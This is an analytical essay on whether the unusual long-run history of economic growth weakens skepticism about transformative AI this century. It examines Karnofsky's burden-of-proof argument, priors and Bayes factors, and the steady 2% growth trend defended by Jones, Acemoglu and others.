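# Does the unusual history of economic growth answer skepticism about transformative AI?

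## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about the last two centuries. For thousands of years before that, it grew so slowly that few people could have noticed the change within a lifetime. Several writers think this history bears on a dispute over whether a forecast of enormous change from artificial intelligence (AI) this century should be judged like any other forecast, or is so outlandish that only overwhelming evidence could make it credible.

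In the usual dispute, a forecaster says that AI will probably transform the world before 2100, and a skeptic answers that the claim is too wild to accept on ordinary evidence. The forecaster then points to a chart of world output over several thousand years, in which the line becomes almost vertical near the present. The forecaster argues that we already live in a very strange period, so nobody should rule out another big change in advance.

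The best-known version comes from Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff wrote much of the research he relied on. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He expected readers to respond to these numbers with "your arguments had better be really good". He thought this was a reasonable first reaction, and he had reacted the same way himself.

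Karnofsky also sets out an economic version of the skeptic's case. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for 200 years, and the AI he has in mind could push that to 100% a year or more. If such a change were coming, growth should already be accelerating, but in the most developed economies it has been stagnating. Karnofsky grants that this makes him doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. He rejects it as an argument about the rest of the century, because growth looks steady only when the record starts around 1800. He also replies to the skeptic from the short history of AI research and the record of past AI hype, but whether the reply from growth succeeds does not depend on those replies.

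### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition concerns effects, a system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments would qualify if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term is therefore looser than *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, and looser still than *superintelligence*, an intellect far beyond ours in virtually every field. Karnofsky also gave some rough tests that were more concrete than the historical analogy. AI would pass one of them if it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labor, the tasks that made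 up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

By 2021 Karnofsky was mostly arguing about something more specific, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) defines it as AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. This could be narrower than AGI, since a system might do all of that and still be useless at many other things. Karnofsky singled it out because he thinks a shortage of minds limits innovation today. AI that could do research, including research into making more such AI cheaply, would remove the shortage. But the definition doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be, and a small one would hardly count as a new industrial revolution.

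Economists more often treat AI as a *general-purpose technology*, as the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable*. A general-purpose technology is one, such as electricity, whose effects spread through the whole economy. This is a much easier standard to meet, because a technology can reach every office and factory without changing the economy's usual growth rate.

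### Growth rates and charts

The forecaster's chart shows *gross world product*, the total output of the world economy in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises from one year to the next. Small differences in that rate have a large effect on the *doubling time*, the number of years the economy takes to double. For low rates, the doubling time is about 70 divided by the percentage, so an economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows 0.1% a year doubles in about 700. At 30% a year, doubling takes a little over two and a half years. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson calls growth above 30% a year *explosive growth*.

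*Frontier growth* is the growth of output per person in the richest economies. It has run at about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. Gross world product can grow faster because it also reflects population growth and the faster growth of poorer countries that are catching up.

Charts of growth can easily mislead when they use a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts of output. On such a chart, anything that grows by a constant percentage eventually looks like an explosion. For example, an economy that grows at exactly 2% a year for 350 years doubles ten times and ends up about a thousand times larger. Its line on a linear chart looks almost flat for the first two centuries and rises steeply in the last few decades, even though the growth rate never changes. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the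 step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line, which bends only if the rate changes.

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), plots the same data twice on a logarithmic axis. The line is straight in the chart that begins in 1950, but jagged and increasingly steep in the one that begins in 5000 BC. If the underlying numbers are right, the steepening is a real acceleration that the skeptic can't attribute to the choice of axis.

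The choice of axes still affects whether the last two centuries look like a break with the past or a continuation of it. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the economist David Roodman (2020) also puts time on a logarithmic scale, counting the years remaining until 2050. On his chart the whole record is close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from it. A straight line on those axes means that the growth rate keeps rising as the economy gets bigger.

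### Priors and the burden of proof

Karnofsky suggests that when people call a claim too wild, they have in mind some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely, whatever the arguments for it. Suppose a founder says that her startup will be the next Google. There are huge numbers of startups, and almost none of them become Google. Startups are the *reference class* here, the set of past cases used to set a starting probability, or *prior*. The founder's prior is very low, though she can still offer evidence that her company is different. A *skeptical prior* about transformative AI is likewise a low starting probability, set before looking at any evidence about AI itself.

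The strength of evidence can be given as a number too. A *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To use it, turn the prior into odds and multiply:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Karnofsky's two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 is odds of 2 to 1. To take two illustrative starting points, someone who begins at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 200 to get there, while someone who begins at 10% (1 to 9) needs a factor of 18. Much of the disagreement over AI forecasts could therefore come from different starting probabilities.

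In this debate, *burden of proof* can mean either how strong the evidence must be before a claim deserves belief, which the Bayes factor measures, or which side has to make the argument. Fisher and Severini mainly mean the second when they say that believers in transformative AI carry a high "argumentative burden". In their view, believers must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and that we could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. The side that has to make the argument may still need only modest evidence to make it.

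### The argument, and three conclusions people draw from it

Karnofsky doesn't number his steps. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. Growth of a few percent a year has existed for only about the last 200 years of human history. This is the *growth anomaly*.
2. The agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the world on the scale that defines transformative AI, so changes of that size have happened before.
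3. The skeptic's low prior depends on treating steady growth of a few percent a year as the normal state of the world.
4. A state of affairs that is so recent, and that began with an upheaval, is a poor guide to what is normal.
5. Therefore nobody should dismiss a forecast of transformative AI this century as an extraordinary claim.

The argument does not depend on any one theory of growth. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* (2021), Karnofsky leaves open whether growth accelerated continuously or jumped from one stable rate to another. He needs only the claim that the modern phase is far shorter and far faster than what came before. The argument has two gaps. Its premises describe an era that has already lasted two centuries, while its forecast is about this century in particular. The growth record also does not show that AI, rather than some other technology, will cause the next change.

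The conclusion is also slippery, because people take at least three different things from these premises.

One conclusion is that the skeptic's objection fails, because slow, steady growth since 1800 is a bad reason to dismiss the forecast. Davidson likewise finds no good economic grounds for dismissing transformative AI this century. This result is modest because it removes one ground for doubt without establishing how probable transformative AI is. A skeptic can still point to other grounds, such as the failure of earlier predictions about AI.

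A bolder conclusion is that the burden of proof shifts. This could mean that the prior should be higher, so that weaker evidence is enough, or that skeptics must now explain why growth should stay at its current rate. If the right prior were 10% rather than 1%, evidence about eleven times weaker would support the same conclusion. But showing that someone had poor grounds for 1% does not establish 10%, which needs its own argument. Karnofsky does go this far. He thinks transformative AI, "or something equally momentous", is somewhat likely this century even before one looks at AI research in detail, though he bases this on more than growth.

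One could also conclude only that the range of plausible futures is wider. If growth has changed sharply before, a forecaster should be less sure of any single path. Karnofsky describes three departures from steady growth: stagnation, explosion and collapse. Someone who had assumed 2% growth a year forever would now have to give each of them some probability. That helps the case for explosive growth, but it also raises the probability that growth fades or civilization collapses before anyone builds transformative AI. Whether the forecast of transformative AI becomes more plausible overall depends on how one divides the probability among these futures, and past instability alone doesn't determine that.

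### Where the argument came from

The idea is more than a century old. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure progress and estimated that world coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He applied the same ratio to ocean steamers, starting with the 30,000 horsepower that a passenger could hire in 1905 and halving it for each earlier decade. This gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which was accurate enough for his purposes. He extended the law forward and expected every American alive in 2000 to know how to control unlimited power. Adams also faced skeptics, and complained that two generations had followed John Stuart Mill in expecting a "stationary period" once the explosion of new power was over.

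According to Fisher and Severini, by 1909 Adams expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population figures and, as Roodman recounts, found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. No population can become infinite, so such a curve must stop matching the actual population before the date it gives.

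In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) replaced the single curve with a series of *growth modes*, long periods that each have their own typical growth rate. He suggested that a new mode might arrive within a century and double the economy in weeks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) opened *Superintelligence*, an influential book on the risks of advanced AI, with the same pattern of ever faster modes, but wrote that "we do not place much weight on this observation". Some readers gave it more weight. In the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*'s summary of the chapter, past jumps in growth make future ones plausible, which in turn makes human-level AI more plausible.

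Karnofsky had made a short version of the argument by 2016. He wrote that, with two epochal transitions in the last 10,000 years or so, it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. In his longer 2021 version, he asks readers to accept more. Adams had extended the historical record forward to predict what was coming. Karnofsky cites a similar extrapolation by Roodman, but mainly as a perspective on the burden of proof. He bases his dates on other evidence, such as estimates of when it will be affordable to train AI models as large as a human brain, which he outlines in *The "most important century" blog post series*.

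### Four positions

Karnofsky argues that an unusual era answers the skeptic, because people living through the fastest growth in history have little reason to find another upheaval far-fetched. Others take the last 150 years as the right baseline, since output per person in the richest economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year throughout. Fisher and Severini describe, without adopting, the view that fast growth is a passing phase that will level off as obstacles multiply and innovations fail to keep up. Davidson describes an "ignorance perspective", which holds that nobody understands long-run growth well enough to predict with confidence that either the acceleration or the steady growth will continue, so history only widens the range of possible futures.

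## The view that an unusual era answers the skeptic

Karnofsky agrees that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. But he writes in the tagline of his August 2021 essay on the burden of proof that transformative AI in the next few decades "is not as extraordinary a claim as one ...". He defends this by presenting a picture of economic history in which upheaval looks less strange, and by trying to answer the reasons people might have for finding the forecast strange.

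### Two charts of the same data

Karnofsky thinks most people have a picture of the economy that he calls "Business As Usual". In this picture, world output rises a few percent in a typical year, and life changes noticeably but slowly enough for people to keep up. 2019 was much like 2018 but hugely different from 1980, and anyone who wanted a few extra years to get used to something new could usually take them. He illustrates this with the chart that starts in 1950, where a single dotted line extends the steady growth into the future.

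The years since 1950 make up only about 1% of the chart that starts in 5000 BC. Several dotted lines on the chart lead off in different directions. Karnofsky drew these lines as rough illustrations, not from a model, so they add no evidence of their own.

The first chart is accurate and useful for forecasting next year's growth, but Karnofsky objects to using it to forecast many decades ahead. Someone who has seen only seventy years of steady growth can easily assume that growth is always steady. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now*, another post on his blog Cold Takes, he predicts that the last few hundred years will probably still look like an outlier billions of years from now. If he is right, people today base their sense of what is normal on a very unusual period.

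The dotted lines stand for three kinds of future. One is stagnation, in which the economy reaches its maximum size and people can only contest how to divide it. Another is explosion, in which output doubles every year, or even every week or hour. Karnofsky thinks this would take a technology that has the same effect as copying human minds, such as advanced AI or "digital people" (simulated humans). The last is collapse, in which a catastrophe kills everyone or civilization never regains today's level of growth. He admits that nothing in the charts suggests collapse, but he includes it because nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI itself could cause one. He rules out growth at today's rate forever, because after about 8,200 years at 2% a year, the economy would have to support several copies of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy.

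Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely of these, because the long-run growth trend bends upward. An explosion, he writes, would "arguably be right on trend". This claim is stronger than he needs to answer the skeptic, and it assumes that growth accelerated more or less continuously. If history was instead a series of separate growth modes, there is no single trend for an explosion to continue. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, he concedes that his case would then be "a bit weaker", though he thinks it would still hold.

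Karnofsky expects that a chart of science and technology would have much the same shape. His evidence is Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which describes important discoveries in order from 4 million BC. About 85% of its pages (553 of 654) deal with the years after 1500. Karnofsky grants that such books may favor the recent past. They almost certainly do, if only because prehistoric inventors left no records, so a page count is a much rougher guide than good output figures would be.

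Karnofsky compares the present to a plane speeding down a runway while the passengers discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable. They don't know about takeoff, but they could at least notice that the situation is temporary. He thinks some people should go on planning for steady growth, but he complained in 2021 that almost all news and analysis took Business As Usual for granted.

### A later use of the chart

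Some writers have since used the chart for more than Karnofsky did. Steve Newman often argues that people overestimate AI's near-term impact, and some readers consider him an AI skeptic. Yet in *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, on the blog Second Thoughts, he puts a graph of world output over the last 2,000 years near the center of his case for enormous change. He calls the growth "hyper-exponential", meaning that the percentage growth rate has been rising.

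Karnofsky uses this history to argue that a big change shouldn't sound absurd, while Newman uses it to help explain why the change might come soon. The world now produces far more than people need for the basics, and much of the surplus goes into new technology, including AI data centers. Newman therefore sees the coming decades as a good candidate for when there will be enough money to push AI to the point where it adapts to new work faster than people can retrain. He thinks there is a strong case that this will happen within 50 years.

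A reader objected in the comments that on a logarithmic axis the graph seems to consist of several stretches of ordinary exponential growth, and has been a straight line since 1950. The reader added that an economy can eventually pass any given size without doing so by 2050. The objection is fair, but it does little to weaken Newman's argument about the surplus, which depends on the world being rich rather than on growth accelerating. However, the surplus in 1970 was also the largest in history up to that point, so the argument can't single out the coming decades without Newman's other evidence, which is mostly about how far AI has come since 1950.

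Karnofsky's set of diverging futures has also spread beyond blogs. Second Thoughts reproduces a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas showing three paths for output, which continues as usual, soars in a "benign singularity", or ends with human extinction.

### What makes a claim sound too wild

The charts only help if the skeptic's doubts come from a mistaken idea of what is normal, so Karnofsky tries to work out where the doubts come from. He expects them to rest on a reference class like the founder's startups, which may be crude but is still relevant. In another of his examples, someone who predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years has to account for the hundreds of years in which it has not become obsolete. A presidential candidate who promises to bring both sides together has to explain why partisanship got worse even though so many earlier candidates promised the same.

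This move is useful because it lets people argue about which reference class the skeptic has in mind and whether the forecast belongs in it, rather than leaving the objection as a feeling. Karnofsky goes through the reference classes he can think of.

The objection that used to worry him most is that very few centuries can be the most important in history. He replies that ours has several unusual features even before anyone looks at AI in detail, such as coming very early in what could be a long future. After allowing for that, he still finds a gap of about a hundredfold between the prior and his own estimate. He cites fast growth and how new computing is as further reasons to think this century special, but doesn't say how much of the gap they close.

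A more practical objection is that people have been trying to build such AI for decades and have failed. Karnofsky answers that decades is not a long time. The field dates from 1956, so the next few decades will account for a large share of all the effort made by then. One report for Open Philanthropy deliberately ignored almost everything about AI except this history of attempts, and still estimated about a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Moving from that estimate to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires evidence with a Bayes factor of 8, which is far from overwhelming.

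Skeptics also object that the world economy doesn't change this fast. Karnofsky replies mainly with the long-run record, and he backs it with Roodman's curve, which implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He suggests that the lack of acceleration over the last 200 years could be a "blip" that new technology will end. This is the weakest point in his reply, because by his own account acceleration paused during the same two centuries that make our era extraordinary. Those centuries support the claim that fast growth is unusual, but they count against the claim that growth keeps speeding up.

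Karnofsky also responds to the objection that excited technologists have always said transformative AI was imminent. An Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts found that hype peaked from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts talked about human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. Karnofsky concludes that there was only one period of excessive optimism, so the record doesn't justify a massive burden of proof. That seems right, although one failed wave of optimism is still some evidence against the next, and there has been no successful wave to offset it.

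Karnofsky's answer to another objection is less convincing. The objection is that people throughout history have claimed enormous stakes for their own causes, and most of them must have been wrong. He replies that it depends on whether his claim has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters than the others. He adds that anyone who has read that far into his series is well placed to judge. But people who read that far into a series about the most important century are not a random sample, and devoted readers of other causes could also claim to be well placed to judge.

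Karnofsky holds that no field studies these questions, so no expert consensus supports or contradicts his claims. He acknowledges that the reports behind his replies on economic growth, past hype and the short history of AI came from the organisation he helped to run. In *AI Timelines*, he adds that outside economists reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth. Outside economists did not review Roodman's work separately, though much of its analysis reappears in Davidson's report.

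### The forecasts and their limits

In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. If it arrives, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that whatever took over would be able to build a stable civilization across the galaxy for billions of years. Starting from the two-thirds figure, these estimates imply a chance of about one in three for the first outcome and one in six for the second. This roughly matches the 15–30% chance he assigns to our living in the "most important century" in one sense or another.

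Karnofsky summarizes a survey in which AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. A minority answered a differently worded question and gave much later dates. The estimate based on the cost of training brain-sized models is more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. None of these numbers comes from the growth charts.

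The growth record is meant only to keep readers from dismissing such estimates before examining them. Karnofsky doesn't use Roodman's projection as his main forecast, and he quotes Roodman's warnings that the model can't fully accommodate a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution and that its projection is best read as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

Karnofsky concedes that steady growth counts against transformative AI arriving by 2036, which is consistent with the rest of his view. If an economic upheaval were fifteen years away, one might expect some sign of it in the growth figures already, but the lack of a sign would be much weaker evidence against an upheaval sixty years away.

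He writes on the *About (+highlights)* page of Cold Takes that the blog is no longer a priority and that he doesn't expect to add much to it, so his more recent statements come from interviews. In August 2025 he made almost the same argument as he had four years earlier, this time in Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025), a podcast episode with Spencer Greenberg. According to a summary of the episode, he said that extrapolating the whole trend would project explosive growth, but that one could also expect collapse. He also said that people imagine the future from all they have ever known, which is "a tiny fraction of human history".

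By July 2025, Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, the AI company that his wife co-founded and leads as president. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that month, notes that this gives him a big financial stake in the company's success. In the interview he reasons mainly from AI research itself. He estimates that if AI systems matched human AI researchers mind for mind, there would be about a 50% chance that the following six to twelve months would bring as much progress as several earlier years did. His financial interest is a reason to check such estimates carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the 2021 argument from growth is sound.

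### Reasoning that would miss the most important century

Near the end of the burden-of-proof essay, Karnofsky discusses a way of reasoning in which some people demand overwhelming evidence for any claim that sounds wild, lacks a robust expert consensus, or resembles other claims about a hugely important cause. He thinks this is dangerous because some people, at some time, will presumably live in the most important century, and "we should be suspicious of any reasoning patterns that would reliably" lead them to conclude that they don't.

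The obvious reply is that a good rule can give the wrong answer in a rare case. Before a lottery draw, every ticket holder should expect to lose. Whoever wins had a false expectation but did not reason badly.

The same goes for centuries. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, exactly one is the most important, and the people in each give their own century a 0.1% chance of being it. Their estimates are perfectly calibrated, because one century in 1,000 is the most important. Yet the people in that century are almost certain that they live in an ordinary one. If they used a rule that led them to the right answer, people in the other 999 centuries who applied it to the same information would wrongly conclude that their own century was the most important.

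Lottery winners can check the numbers afterwards, and Karnofsky allows for overwhelming evidence. In a footnote he says only that we shouldn't assume it will always be available when we need it. Strong but not overwhelming evidence might be certain to appear in the important century and also appear by chance in 2% of ordinary ones, giving it a Bayes factor of 50. About 20 ordinary centuries would then see this evidence, along with the important one, so people who see it should put their chances of being in the important century at about 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Those who are in the important century would be unlucky not to have stronger evidence, but 5% would still be the right estimate given the evidence they had.

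Karnofsky's rule therefore fails as a general test of reasoning, but it does catch two mistakes: staying at 0.1% after seeing evidence that should move you to 5%, and counting the same doubt twice. A true warning about the most important century would probably also sound wild, and it might well come before any field of experts existed to confirm it. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% because wild claims are usually false has already accounted for the claim's wildness, and shouldn't lower the estimate again for the same reason.

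The calibration reply is also weaker against the forecast of transformative AI than against the claim about the most important century, because only one century can be the most important, while any number could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. A reader can therefore accept the AI forecast and still think the claim about the most important century is very unlikely.

Karnofsky makes a better defense in *AI Timelines* by appealing to the stakes. When he worked at GiveWell, people sometimes told him that demanding randomized trials for every charity would rule out some of the best chances to do good, and he thinks they were right. Likewise, he accepts "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in order to do the right thing when it matters most. This is a sensible policy for action. People insure their houses against fires that they don't expect, and a 5% chance of living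 in the most important century could justify a great deal of research and preparation. But high stakes are no reason to raise the estimate from 5% to the 15–30% that Karnofsky believes. False alarms also have a downside, since the same argument could justify attention to many other causes.

Karnofsky applies a stricter test when he assesses particular dangers from AI. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes asking whether the same reasoning would have worried people 50 years ago, when they would have been "crying wolf". The growth argument does poorly on this test. Growth was already far out of line with the past in 1975, and in 1904, when Adams drew up his law of acceleration. Anyone reading the long-run chart in either year would have had the same reason not to dismiss a transformation in the decades ahead. This doesn't refute Karnofsky, who asks only that people keep the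 possibility open, as they could reasonably have done in 1904. But the chart supported that possibility just as well then, so his reasons for giving transformative AI a two-thirds probability this century must come from elsewhere.

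## The view that 150 years of steady growth is the right baseline

Karnofsky's long-run chart is a good answer to anyone who thinks the economy never changes much, but a weaker one to skeptics who agree that the last two centuries were extraordinary and focus on growth within that period. Since about 1870, one invention after another has transformed daily life in the richest countries, yet income per person there has kept growing at about the same rate. Until someone shows otherwise, these skeptics expect AI to have much the same effect on growth as those inventions did.

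### What the trend survived

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Summer 2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. In his plot of income per person since 1870 on a logarithmic axis, the Great Depression and the Second World War appear as a dip and a rebound, but income never stays far from the 2% line for long.

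In a passage reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, Jones lists inventions of those years and writes that "apparently none of these innovations changed" the long-run growth rate. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and fifty years later electricity had transformed factories and cities. The internal combustion engine, airplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet followed. Many of these were general-purpose technologies.

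This is a much better objection than "things never change", because it accepts Jones's chart, in which growth of 2% a year since 1870 has made the average American more than twenty times richer. The skeptic argues that it took a series of technological revolutions to produce that ordinary 2% growth. Showing that AI is revolutionary is therefore not enough to show that growth will speed up, since electricity was also revolutionary and growth stayed at about 2%.

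The objection doesn't depend on a low opinion of AI either. The journal's managing editor, who writes Conversable Economist, accepts that AI has improved very quickly and will continue to, but he expects it to have only a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two. His best example is computing. An ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone who had foreseen this advance in 1970 could easily have predicted explosive economic growth, which didn't happen.

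Karnofsky would reply that AI is different because it could automate research itself. But Jones points out that many earlier inventions, such as better scientific instruments, also automated some of the work of finding new ideas. Technology has long been speeding up research, yet growth has stayed near 2%.

Jones's explanation is that ideas get harder to find. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate, from a paper Jones co-wrote, that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years. The economy therefore needed a series of big ideas just to keep growing at the same rate. If electricity had been the last one, its benefits would eventually have run out and growth would have slowed.

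If this is right, electricity could have had a large effect on growth even though growth was no faster afterwards, because without it growth might have been much slower. AI could likewise be enormously important without changing the growth rate. But this explanation also makes the 2% trend look less secure, because it requires two large forces to have roughly cancelled out for 150 years. That balance might not last, and a big enough boost to research could push growth above 2%.

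Growth has also been less steady than a 150-year chart suggests. According to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, US output per hour grew 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged only 1.6% since. It doubles in about 30 years at the first rate and about 44 at the second. The Decoder reports that economist Erik Brynjolfsson puts productivity growth in 2025 at around 2.7% and thinks AI is already contributing. The data are noisy, and the strong growth in output could reflect spending on AI infrastructure. Even if the improvement is entirely due to AI, one year at 2.7% is not far above the postwar average, so it is too early to call it a break with the trend.

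### Jones's two scenarios

Jones presents steady growth as only one of two scenarios and calls an acceleration "distinctly possible", so it would be unfair to count him as a skeptic. In the steady-growth scenario, AI is the latest in a series of great ideas. Growth would slow without it, and with it the 2% trend might last another 50 years.

In the other scenario, AI agents learn to do most coding and then help design better algorithms and chips, which improves the agents. Eventually there could be billions of virtual research assistants, able to do anything a human assistant can do on a computer. They could invent new medical technologies and design better robots, which would take over physical work as well. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) concedes that any of these steps might fail, but he doesn't see one that has to.

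Jones told the audience that he had used the 2% chart in his PhD dissertation and had spent his career on it, so his bias was toward the pessimistic scenario. Yet he was persuaded that AI could be different over the next 25 years, and he described another stretch of 2% growth as the "worst case scenario". He changed his mind partly because OpenAI's o1 Pro took five minutes to solve a problem that had taken him a couple of hours that morning. So he starts from the historical trend but revises his view based on evidence about AI.

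He and a co-author also built a model of the economy that allows for both scenarios. In the model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, while tasks that resist automation hold growth back. They fitted the model to US data since the 1950s. In Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, the growth rates he marks rise from 2% to 3% on a chart that runs to 2160 if AI continues the past pattern of automation. If every task improves as fast as computer chips have, they rise from 2% to 13% on a chart that ends in 2055.

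A model that matches decades of steady growth can still produce a sharp acceleration, which challenges the view that the trend alone rules one out. But the model isn't independent evidence that growth will accelerate, because the economists built the feedback into it, and the sharp acceleration depends on an assumption about how fast everything improves.

### Why the forecaster might owe extraordinary evidence

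Other writers do put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a break from the trend. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in The Gradient by a journalist and an AI researcher, observes that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. It treats this as a baseline and argues that "only strong evidence should cause us to expect something hugely different".

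The two writers don't rule out an acceleration. They think AI can be "transformative" in the way the internet was, by raising productivity and changing habits, which is a much lower standard than Karnofsky's. Even if they are right that AI will resemble the internet, that leaves open how likely a new industrial revolution is.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low prior probability. He argues that defenders can't overcome this by showing that such growth is physically possible or by offering "a few suggestive considerations". He thinks they need "many excellent reasons" to believe that these unusual growth rates will occur, and that a low credence is appropriate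 until they supply them.

Thorstad sets the bar so high because the hypothesis needs growth to continue across many orders of magnitude, so fast growth at the start isn't enough. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and approaches infinity as it nears 18 months.

Transformative AI doesn't require anything like this. An economy growing at 10% a year, five times the usual US rate, would still take about seven years to double. Thorstad also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and he says in a footnote that weaker economic claims "merit serious consideration", though they are highly contentious. It would be a mistake to cite his paper as an argument that transformative AI, or some of the milder versions of the singularity, have a tiny prior. *Rebooting the Singularity*,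 a paper defending the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical criticism, describes the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Someone could believe in that without accepting Bostrom's 18-month figure.

Thorstad may also be counting some of his doubts twice. The first of his five reasons for doubt is that the claim is extraordinary. The others are that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, that physical limits constrain it, and that huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance. These are serious reasons, but if they are also why the growth rates seem so improbable, his low prior already includes them. A skeptic who cites both the 2% trend and the difficulty of finding new ideas runs the same risk, since the second may explain the first.

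### How far ahead to look

Fisher and Severini think much of this dispute depends on the choice of time frame, which they say no scientific proof can settle. Believers in transformative AI often look for patterns since the start of humanity, or even since the Big Bang, while mainstream social scientists mostly study much shorter periods. Fisher and Severini compare research on the longest time scales to a science that doesn't yet have a basic framework, so its researchers have no agreed way to resolve disagreements.

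Anyone who extends a 7,000-year growth trend into this century therefore needs some reason to think that farming villages, steam engines and software companies all belong to one process. Karnofsky's argument depends less on this assumption, since he mainly uses the long chart to question people's sense of what is normal.

But the skeptic has chosen a time frame too. Extending the 2% line to 2100 assumes that whatever has governed growth since 1870 will continue to do so. Fisher and Severini accept that every position in the debate has to take a view on time frames. They also blame the poor state of long-run research partly on academics, who have mostly ignored the subject.

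Some skeptics prefer not to look so far ahead. Fisher and Severini cite Margaret Boden, a philosopher who doubted both the singularity and the value of long-term thinking about it. They put the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in the same group because he limits his best-known estimate of AI's effects to about ten years.

That estimate comes from Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and the main calculation is simple. He estimates that AI could affect about 20% of US labor tasks, measured by the wages paid for them. Firms could profitably use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, and would save an average of 14.4% of the cost of each. Multiply these together:

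0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

This is a rise of about 0.66% in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) over the decade. He lowers it to 0.53% because he expects AI to help less with tasks that are hard to learn. When he allows for extra investment, he estimates that output would rise by about 0.9% to 1.6%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year adds about 22% over ten years, so a gain of this size would barely show on Jones's chart.

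Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on its inputs. The cost savings come from experiments published in 2023, which used much weaker AI models than today's, and the 23% comes from a study of computer vision. More importantly, the estimate leaves out the mechanism Karnofsky cares about most, which is AI changing how science is done. Acemoglu omits it because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. This is a judgment about one decade, so Fisher and Severini go too far if they take it as a refusal to consider the long run.

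Acemoglu's view has changed little since then. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, an interview for *Fortune*, reports that Acemoglu expects a productivity gain of about 0.55% over the next decade. Acemoglu also said that huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. Karnofsky could agree that such gains would need AI that capable, but the two disagree about how soon it will arrive, and they can't settle that with a chart of past growth.

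A skeptic who thinks we can't say anything useful about what happens more than ten years from now has no basis for calling a forecast about 2060 improbable. Acemoglu's original ten-year forecast ends around 2034, two years before the earliest date in Karnofsky's 2021 forecast, so both could turn out to be right.

### A small slice of history, or the relevant one?

The obvious reply to the 2% growth baseline is that 150 years is a tiny sample. It covers about 2% of the period in Karnofsky's long-run chart and begins after growth had sped up. The Gradient's essay concedes that growth was once zero, or at least much closer to it.

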